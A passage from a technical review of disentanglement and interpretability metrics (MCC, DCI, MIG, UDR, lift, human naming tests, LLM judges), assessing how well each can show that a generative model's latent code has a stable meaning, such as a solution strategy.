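2. For each part and each factor, run a statistical test of whether the two are independent once all the other factors are known.
3. Record a link wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the differences between the recorded links and the expected ones.

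A perfect match scores 0, but even a perfect code will sometimes score higher because the tests can detect links that don't exist. At a 5% significance level, with two factors that the code should not record, a perfect code would average at most 0.1 if the tests never missed a real link. Over 50 simulated data sets of 4,096 examples each, the properly trained code averaged 0.12, a poorly trained one averaged 1.18, and the spoiled one scored 2 every time.

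T-MEX can detect the exclusive-or relabelling if the tester includes the type of list as a factor. Once the procedure is known, the label depends completely on whether the first number is odd, so the test finds a link that shouldn't exist. A mutual information table misses this link because the label and the type of list are independent when the procedure is unknown.

But the tester has to think of the right feature. Suppose the labels swap on a tenth of the lists and the tester includes only the procedure and the layout as factors. The label still depends on the procedure, as it should, and T-MEX records only whether a dependence exists, not how strong it is, so it gives a perfect 0.

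Yao and colleagues also tried T-MEX on data from a real experiment, in which researchers filmed groups of three ants to measure how a treatment affects grooming. A model's code for grooming should depend on the treatment only through the ants' behaviour. If the code represented the same behaviour differently in treated ants, the estimated effect of the treatment would be wrong.

Yao and colleagues calculated T-MEX for 2,400 models and compared those with more than 80% accuracy. Models with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller average errors in the estimated effect than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The models with a T-MEX of 0 also classified grooming more accurately on average, which may explain part of the difference.

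### Missing, redundant and extra dimensions

Joshi and colleagues use an electric circuit to explain redundancy. Voltage is current times resistance, so a code that records current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage. A good score should distinguish this code from one that records only current, which does lose information.

MCC doesn't detect missing factors, because in this test it scores only the factors that have a matching dimension. It stayed at 1 even when a code kept only one factor out of ten. A one-dimensional code that kept the layout but lost the procedure would therefore get a perfect score.

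R² did better when the missing factor depended on just one other. If one factor is the cube of another, a regression can recover it from the factor that remains. When the missing factor depended on two others, the regression didn't recover it, and R² fell even though no information had been lost. No score in the study detected this kind of redundancy. Joshi and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the scores. That seems too strong for R², since a better predictor with enough data should be able to learn a simple product. But the limitation is fundamental for scores that compare one dimension with one factor at a time, for the same reason that MIG misses the exclusive-or.

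A proof and an experiment give conflicting results for DCI disentanglement. The proof shows that, with enough data, the score stays at 1 when a code drops independent factors, because a factor that the code doesn't represent has no importance and so no weight. In the experiment, however, the score falls steadily, possibly because predictors trained on limited data find spurious importance for the missing factors.

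Extra dimensions cause different errors. When every dimension mixed the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were no less mixed. When codes kept the factors separate but spread each one over several dimensions, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten. T-MEX also failed the tests for redundant factors and for extra dimensions.

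### High scores from noise

MCC chooses the best pairing of dimensions and factors after looking at the data, so even pure noise will produce some good matches by luck. For m dimensions and n examples, Joshi and colleagues derive a chance level of roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

In experiments, a code made of noise got an MCC of 0.83 when it had as many dimensions as there were factors and half as many as there were examples. DCI disentanglement rose moderately under similar conditions. R² stayed near 0 because it was calculated on examples that the regression had not seen.

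They call MCC unreliable when the number of dimensions exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples. This rule doesn't follow from their formula, which gives 0.48 for ten dimensions and 20 examples but only 0.05 for 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 examples, although the ratio is the same. The formula also underestimates the 0.83 that they measured. They also recommend scoring a random code with the same number of dimensions and examples and reporting the result as a baseline, which is safer than relying on the rule.

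Chance levels depend on the number of factors. In the FactorVAE test, a guess is right about one time in six when there are six factors and half of the time when there are two. A score of 0.6 is therefore well above chance on a data set with six factors but only slightly above chance when the only two factors are procedure and layout.

### When one factor causes another

IRS penalises a dimension that moves when its own factor stays fixed and another factor changes. This makes sense if the factors can vary separately. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes images of a pendulum whose angle affects the position of its shadow, so these two factors cannot vary separately.

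Suppose a pendulum's shadow is 5 cm from a fixed mark, with 3 cm due to the pendulum's angle and 2 cm due to everything else. A generative model could describe this correctly with one number for the angle and another for the remaining 2 cm. A tester then keeps the shadow at 5 cm but turns the pendulum so its angle contributes only 1 cm. The second number has to change from 2 to 4, or the model would put the shadow in the wrong place. If the tester treats that number as the code for shadow position, IRS counts this necessary change as a fault.

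Ong and colleagues, however, call such a code spurious because it hides the effect of the angle on the shadow. They prove that an encoder can replace causally related factors with independent numbers like these.

A code that records the shadow's position directly would avoid this penalty but can be penalized for another reason. To find the largest change, the tester may need images that combine one shadow position with every possible angle, including physically impossible combinations. An encoder trained on real scenes was not trained on the impossible images, and because IRS uses the maximum, one unusual output could determine the score. Strategy codes can have the same problem. If one sorting procedure always takes more steps than another on a given list, no valid solution can combine the slower procedure with the faster one's number of steps.

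### Fourteen thousand image models

Locatello and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the scores in 2020. They trained six VAE methods on eight data sets, with six settings per method and 50 random seeds, for 14,400 combinations in all. The results are mainly of historical interest because the models were small image VAEs with ten-dimensional codes, of types introduced in 2017 and 2018.

A model sometimes counted as disentangled on one score but not on another, partly because the scores used different definitions of disentanglement and partly because they used different ways of estimating how each dimension relates to each factor. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors. They also found no clear evidence that disentangled codes reduce the number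 of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

The training penalties made the dimensions of codes sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But the scores used the encoder's average codes, and in many models the dimensions of these were more correlated than those of the sampled codes. For two of the methods, including β-VAE, which increases the weight on the KL term, a stronger penalty made the dimensions of the average codes substantially more correlated.

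Disentanglement scores can vary a lot with the random seed. Roy and colleagues measured DCI disentanglement for β-VAE on dSprites and got an average of 0.305 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.129. When they kept the seed fixed and doubled the KL weight from 4 to 8, the score changed by only 0.087.

Locatello and colleagues also prove that no method can learn disentangled codes from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose the first number in a code controls an object's size and the second controls its brightness, and that both follow the same bell curve independently. Now replace them with

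z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each one now depends on both size and brightness. A generator that first reverses this calculation produces the same images. Both versions therefore fit the training data equally well, just as a stable code and a relabelled one have the same loss.

Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any code with two or more independent continuous dimensions, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one. Training can still find the right code in practice if the network's inductive biases suit the structure of the data. They therefore argue that researchers should state these biases and any supervision they use.

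### Six models and four scores

Roy and colleagues also compared their six autoencoders on 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated images with six factors, using three seeds for each. The autoencoders were the plain VAE, the β-VAE, the VQ-VAE, which has a codebook, and three methods that add penalties to separate the factors. One of these methods, FactorVAE, has the same name as the score. The table gives averages over the seeds.

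| Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | SAP | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 0.424 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.226 |
| Plain VAE | 0.669 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.766 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.681 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.778 |
| FactorVAE | 0.749 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.802 |
| β-VAE | 0.805 | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.871 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0.996 |

DIP-VAE-II, which penalises correlations between dimensions, scores higher than β-VAE on DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score, but β-VAE's MIG is almost twice as high. The two are effectively tied on SAP, because DIP-VAE-II is ahead by only 0.007 and its standard deviation is 0.076. Roy and colleagues say that β-VAE leads on SAP, which contradicts their own figures. The DCI figure for DIP-VAE-II covers only two seeds, because unused dimensions made the calculation return minus infinity for the third.

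Duplicated factors could explain why the scores rank different models first. A ten-dimensional code can store some of the six factors twice. An exact copy reduces a factor's MIG to zero, but DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score don't penalise copies, as long as each dimension records only one factor. Copies are harmless if the goal is for each dimension to have one meaning, and DIP-VAE-II may well be the better model for that purpose. There is more reason to prefer a high MIG when the goal is to control a factor by changing a single dimension.

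Roy and colleagues also report BetaVAE scores between 0.225 and 0.238 for all six models, not far above the chance level of about 0.17. A fault in the calculation seems the more likely explanation, because a code with a FactorVAE score of 0.996 should also make the fixed factor easy for a linear classifier to identify. Roy and colleagues conclude instead that the BetaVAE score is too coarse to distinguish the models.

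### Where the scores still work

Apart from the top two models, all four scores rank the autoencoders in the same order. They agree even on small differences. With the settings that Roy and colleagues used, the training loss of β-TC-VAE is mathematically identical to that of the plain VAE, so the gap between them mostly shows how much results vary by chance. All four scores still rate the same one higher, which suggests that they measure a real difference between the trained codes, even when that difference isn't evidence about the training method.

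Developers designed the scores for synthetic data sets like 3DShapes. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement reliable when the factors are independent and the code has one dimension per factor. (R² can't show whether a code mixes the factors, so it is reliable only as a measure of information.) In their tests with twice as many dimensions as factors, the scores still separated mixed codes from unmixed ones. The scores can therefore help testers choose between models on a benchmark with known factors, especially when they report several scores with a random baseline and repeat training with different seeds.

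Strategy codes meet only some of these conditions. Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark has labelled, independent strategies within each task family, but their code has far more dimensions than there are factors. The strategy is also a single property with three unordered values, while MCC and R² require numeric factors. Assigning 1, 2 and 3 to left-to-right, right-to-left and pairwise addition would impose a meaningless order. Joshi and colleagues' tests also don't cover discrete factors or encoders that sample their codes, as VAE encoders do, so good results on image benchmarks are only weak evidence that the same scores would rank strategy codes correctly.

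## How can meaning be tested without labels for the strategies?

A short program can identify the strategy used for addition, but there is usually no such program for an essay, a proof or a reply in a conversation. If one code produces two proofs, somebody has to decide whether they use the same strategy, and careful readers may disagree. Often nobody has listed the possible strategies.

### Borrowing labels from dialogue research

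In 2018, Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi wanted a latent code to select what kind of reply a dialogue system gives. They required each value of the code to mean the same thing in every conversation, because otherwise nobody could work out its meaning by collecting the replies that share it. They argue that a conditional VAE doesn't meet this requirement. Its training encourages the code to carry information about the reply given the conversation, I(Y;Z|X), and the code can do that even if its meaning changes between conversations.

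Their encoder therefore sees only the reply. They tried training it with a generator that reconstructs the reply from its code, and with one that predicts the utterances before and after the reply. They then trained a separate generator to write replies from the conversation and the code, and a router that proposes codes from the conversation. Hiding the conversation from the encoder doesn't rule out relabelling, though, because a reply such as "Tom is at 753 University Ave" still carries information about what came before.

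To check the codes, they used labels from two collections, Switchboard (telephone calls) and Daily Dialog (everyday conversations). Both label dialogue acts, meaning what an utterance does, such as asking a question. They scored the codes by homogeneity, scaled to run from 0 to 1 as 1 − H(S|Z)/H(S), where S is now the dialogue-act label.

| Training task | Switchboard: act | Switchboard: topic | Daily Dialog: act | Daily Dialog: emotion |
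|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the utterance | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Predict its neighbours | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Even the best code removes less than half of the uncertainty about the act. A code with a low score may still have a stable meaning, since it may consistently record something that the annotators didn't label. The lowest scores may also be partly due to chance. The codes had up to 125 values, and Switchboard has 42 acts. If the acts were equally common, 125 values assigned at random to 10,000 utterances would score roughly 0.08.

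### From a name to a prediction

A third collection had no such labels, so Zhao and colleagues asked people to name the codes. Two experts read five random utterances with the same code and wrote a name that covered as many of them as possible. Five crowd workers then saw the name with five other utterances from that code and selected the ones that fitted. To discourage random selection, the researchers also included some utterances from elsewhere. The names fitted 71.3% of the new utterances for the reconstruction encoder and 74.9% for the other encoder.

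This order is right because the name is tested on outputs that its author hasn't seen. But a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the name fits outputs from other codes. For example, one name in the study was "requests", which could fit many utterances in a collection where people ask for directions and appointments. The workers also agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.48.

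A stricter version for a generator would go like this:

1. Generate outputs with one code on randomly chosen inputs, and write a name for the code.
2. Fix the name and choose new inputs.
3. Generate outputs for the new inputs with this code and with others.
4. Mix these outputs and ask someone who doesn't know their codes which ones fit the name.
5. Subtract the share of other codes' outputs that fit from the share of this code's outputs that fit.

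A name that fits 75% of the code's own outputs and 60% of the other outputs scores only 15 points. A more specific name that fits 75% of the code's own outputs but only 5% of the others scores 70 points.

A small held-out set can expose a serious error. If a code's labels swap on a fifth of the lists, 14 new lists have a 96% chance of including at least one on which the name is wrong. If they swap on a tenth, 29 new lists give a 95% chance. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more lists.

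Zhao and colleagues also tested their generator automatically, by running each generated reply through the encoder to see whether it recovered the code. With the reconstruction codes and no further training for this purpose, the encoder recovered the code for 84.7% to 93.5% of replies, depending on the collection. This shows that the generator uses the code, but not that the code has one meaning. If the encoder gives the same code to weather reports and appointments, a reply of either kind counts as correct.

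### How the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often name a unit in a neural network by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this method can be badly misleading. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They looked for the sentences that gave one of these numbers, neuron 221, its highest values. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and often started with a date, and in novels they mentioned documents and business cards.

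To check whether this was typical, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random groups. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions in BERT's space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern didn't show that a neuron had a special role.

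Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each collection. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the top ten sentences tend to share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent it. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four. Part of the drop is noise, since one irregular step breaks a steady trend, but 1.6% is still far more than chance would produce if the neurons and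 words were unrelated.

BERT is an old model with no latent code that controls an output, so these percentages may not apply to current systems, but the sampling problem does. Suppose a code produces left-to-right addition on 90% of lists and pairwise addition on the rest, and the encoder is most confident about the pairwise solutions. A tester who reads only the ten examples with the highest confidence would name the code "in pairs" and be wrong on 90% of lists. Random sampling avoids this error, but only for the kinds of input in the sample. For example, testing neuron 221 on new inputs from the same collection would still have confirmed that it responds to questions about songs.

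### Counting concepts under each code

With labels for concepts, such as the objects in a picture, a tester can skip the naming and count how often each concept occurs with each code. The usual measure is lift:

lift = P(concept | code) / P(concept).

A lift of 1 means that the concept is no more common with the code than overall.

*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used such counts to study a memory module for language models that also process images. At two layers, the module turns each token's hidden state into 128 symbols, each with 16 possible values. It uses short runs of these symbols to look up stored vectors in a table, then feeds those vectors back into the model. The same question of whether a value has a stable meaning applies to these codes, although they were not designed to select a strategy.

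They looked for associations in 7,000 images and tested them on 3,000 others, correcting for factors such as a token's position. Of the 14,002 associations they could test on the new images, 65.85% held up. All the images came from one collection, COCO, so this check would not detect changes between collections, such as those that occurred in BERT.

A concept can be reliably associated with a code value and still be a poor name for it. One code value raised the probability of "giraffe" from 2.37% to 21.70%, a lift of 9.2, but 78% of its occurrences had no giraffe, so the name "giraffe" would usually be wrong. Another raised the probability of "person" from 53.60% to 63.25%, a lift of only 1.2. No code could have a lift above 1.9 for "person" because the concept is so common.

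The 128 symbols were more informative together than separately. Zheng and colleagues matched each new token with the ten reference examples whose symbols differed from its own in the fewest places, and predicted its concepts from those examples. Predictions from the hidden states beat a baseline, and this method recovered 66% to 84% of that advantage. Adding up the effects of single symbols recovered only 32% to 55%. Much of the meaning is therefore in combinations of symbols, which a dictionary with one entry per value would miss.

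The base rate also matters when measuring which codes are associated with one another. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCode*, store facts from conversations for later use by a language model and give each fact a set of discrete codes. When a question contains code a, the system also retrieves facts that contain codes often found with a. It ranks these codes by how often they occur with a, without dividing by how common they are overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 facts contain a. Code b is in 900 facts, including 90 of those 100, and code c is in 50 facts, including 40 of them. Code b has a lift of 1 and code c has a lift of 8, but the system ranks b higher. The system uses associated codes only to add to the results of an ordinary search, which limits the effect of this ranking.

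MemCode answered 78.40% of questions correctly on one test of long-term memory, compared with 61.00% for plain retrieval with the same language model. Stable codes could have contributed to the gain, because a question and a stored fact need compatible codes to match. But the system also rewrites conversations into separate facts and merges duplicates, so the gain doesn't measure what the codes mean.

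### Why a high lift doesn't show an effect

In the Lngram model, the image determines the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the codes. A giraffe in the image can therefore make the "giraffe" code more likely and also make the model write "giraffe", so lift would be just as high even if the code had no effect on the text.

Zheng and colleagues switched off the module at both layers. This changed the most probable next token for 6 of 48 images in one model and for none in another. The prompt asked for a brief description, so this token was presumably the first word of the answer, which is often just "A" or "The". The small number of changes is therefore weak evidence that the memory matters little. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the giraffe code, because it removed every code at once. To test that code, a researcher would set it for images without giraffes and check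 whether the descriptions mention giraffes.

### Letting people operate the code

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, devised a test in which people change the code without needing names for its parts. A person sees two images from the same generator, with a slider or set of buttons for each part of the first image's code, and tries to adjust the first image until it matches the second closely enough. After trying for about half a minute, depending on the data, the person may skip to the next pair.

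The table shows the share of pairs that people completed, with 15 participants per dataset. Sinelines is a dataset of curves that combine a straight line and a wave. The reference generator has one control for each true factor, such as size or slope. A plain autoencoder has no penalty that shapes its code.

| Generator | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
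| Reference generator | 75% | 83% |

On handwritten digits, where the true factors are unknown, the completion rate was 38% with a plain autoencoder and 73% with a model trained to keep the digit separate from the style. In a smaller study, participants could also type in labels for the controls. Four people independently labelled one of the second model's controls "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit", but they gave the autoencoder's controls few labels.

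The comparison task gave very different results. People saw example images with low, medium and high values of one control and guessed its value for a new image. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the reference generator. Interviews suggested that they matched shapes without trying to understand the control. People could do the same in a held-out naming test if they can see the original examples while judging the new ones.

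Completion rates can also overstate how consistent a relabelled code is. Participants who didn't understand a control moved it back and forth and watched whether the match improved, which works even if the control reverses on some images. The direction of the first movement would be a better measure. If a control reverses on a fifth of the images, someone who knows its usual direction will start the wrong way on a fifth of the trials. Ross and colleagues recorded the direction of every movement, so this analysis should be possible.

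A version of the test for strategies could show someone a solution to one problem and ask which code will produce the same strategy on another. With three codes, a random guess is right a third of the time, and unlimited attempts would guarantee success, so only the first choice should count. For images, a formula determined when two pictures matched, but most participants in the digit interviews said it didn't fit their sense of similarity. For proofs or essays, somebody would again have to decide whether two outputs share a strategy.

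### Agreement between training runs

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) avoid human judgement by training the same model several times from different random starting weights and comparing the codes. They assume that runs which separate the factors will find much the same code, while runs which mix them will each mix them differently.

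For two runs, let R_ab be the strength of the relation between dimension a of the first code and dimension b of the second, ignoring its sign. Let r_a be the largest entry in row a and r_b the largest in column b. The score, called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), is

UDR = [Σ_a r_a² / Σ_b R_ab + Σ_b r_b² / Σ_a R_ab] / (d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ count the dimensions that carry information in each run, and the outer sums include only those dimensions. If two codes have two dimensions each, with matching entries of 0.9 and other entries of 0.1, every term is 0.81/1 and the score is 0.81. If all four entries are 0.7, every term is 0.49/1.4 and the score is 0.35. Each model's final score is the median over its comparisons with other runs.

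On two image datasets with known factors, the UDR ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that use labels. Those four rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. A later paper, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022), also compares pairs of models, but by how they change during training.

Runs can agree closely even when they all miss the same factors. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used UDR to guide training and found models that agreed closely but captured only the factors with the largest effect on the image. One such model had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of only 0.198 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.210.

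Agreement between runs is a similarly limited test of strategy codes. Suppose two runs each swap their labels on a tenth of the lists. If each run swaps an independent random tenth, the codes agree on 82% of solutions, so comparing them reveals the problem. If both swap whenever the last number is 7, the codes agree on every solution. Both runs could easily learn such a simple rule. They could also both record the length of the solution instead of the procedure. Agreement is therefore better evidence that training finds the same code each time than that the code means what the user intends.

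### Language models as judges

For long texts, it is often most practical to ask a language model which strategy an output uses. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) did something similar, using a model to classify each record of mathematical reasoning as mainly trying to solve the problem or mainly concluding that it has no solution. On 100 records, the model's kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.96. This agreement is excellent, but the two behaviours are much easier to tell apart than, say, two methods of proof.

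Most other evidence concerns whether answers are correct. The judges that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed as human-like had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. In *QuArch* (2025), a test on computer architecture, a model agreed with the experts' consensus on 89.41% of answers, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 90.92%. The paper treats these figures as comparable, which understates the experts' advantage. When two experts disagreed, a third sided with one of them, so each expert matched the consensus about 95.5% of the time on average. Part of the experts' advantage arises because their own votes determined the consensus.

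A model judge's reliability also depends on the question. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the majority of model judges matched the human majority on 54 of 55 comparisons of specific attributes, but on only 13 of 22 overall verdicts. The researchers had marked nearly all the listed cases as contested, so 13 of 22 isn't a typical rate. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) cites a study of 20 language datasets in which agreement between models and people varied widely. It seems wise to ask a judge about definite features, such as whether a proof assumes the opposite of its conclusion, and to check its answers against people's on the actual task.

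### Judge errors and measured consistency

Random errors by the judge make a code look less consistent than it is. Suppose two procedures are equally common and the judge labels each solution independently, with probability w of choosing the wrong procedure. The transfer test's chance-corrected score is then multiplied by (1 − 2w)². With w = 0.1, a perfectly stable code has a corrected score of 0.64 and an agreement of 0.82, the same as a code that swaps its labels on a tenth of the lists.

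A judge can also make a code look more consistent than it is. Suppose the code controls only the layout, and the procedure is random, so two solutions use the same procedure half the time. The judge sees two solutions together. In 30% of pairs, it answers "same strategy" if the layouts match and "different" if they don't. In the other 70%, it answers correctly. Two solutions with the same code always have the same layout, so the measured agreement is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, rather than the true 0.5.

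| Code | Judge | True agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Wrong on 10% of solutions | 1 | 0.82 |
| Swapped on a tenth of lists | Always right | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Swapped on a tenth of lists | Wrong on 10% of solutions | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Layout only | Follows layout in 30% of pairs | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If the tester knows the judge's error rate w, dividing the corrected score by (1 − 2w)² removes the effect of random errors. But w is hard to measure precisely. If people check 100 of the judge's labels and find 10 errors, the 95% interval for w runs from about 5.5% to 17%. If the measured score is 0.64, the true score could then be anywhere from 0.81 to the maximum of 1.

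The correction also assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on the list. If the judge mislabels every solution to a certain tenth of the lists, a stable code looks exactly like a relabelled one. Using several solutions per list would not help, because the judge would make the same mistake on all of them. To catch such errors, people have to check labels from each type of problem.

A fresh code doesn't remove the layout bias either. Its layout matches only half the time, so the measured agreement is 0.5 and the real code still appears to have an effect. Labelling each solution separately reduces the bias. If the judge relies on layout for 30% of single solutions, the corrected score is 0.09, versus 0.30 when it compares pairs. The tester can also put all solutions into the same layout first. Adding a second judge may not help, because two models with the same bias would make the same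 mistakes.
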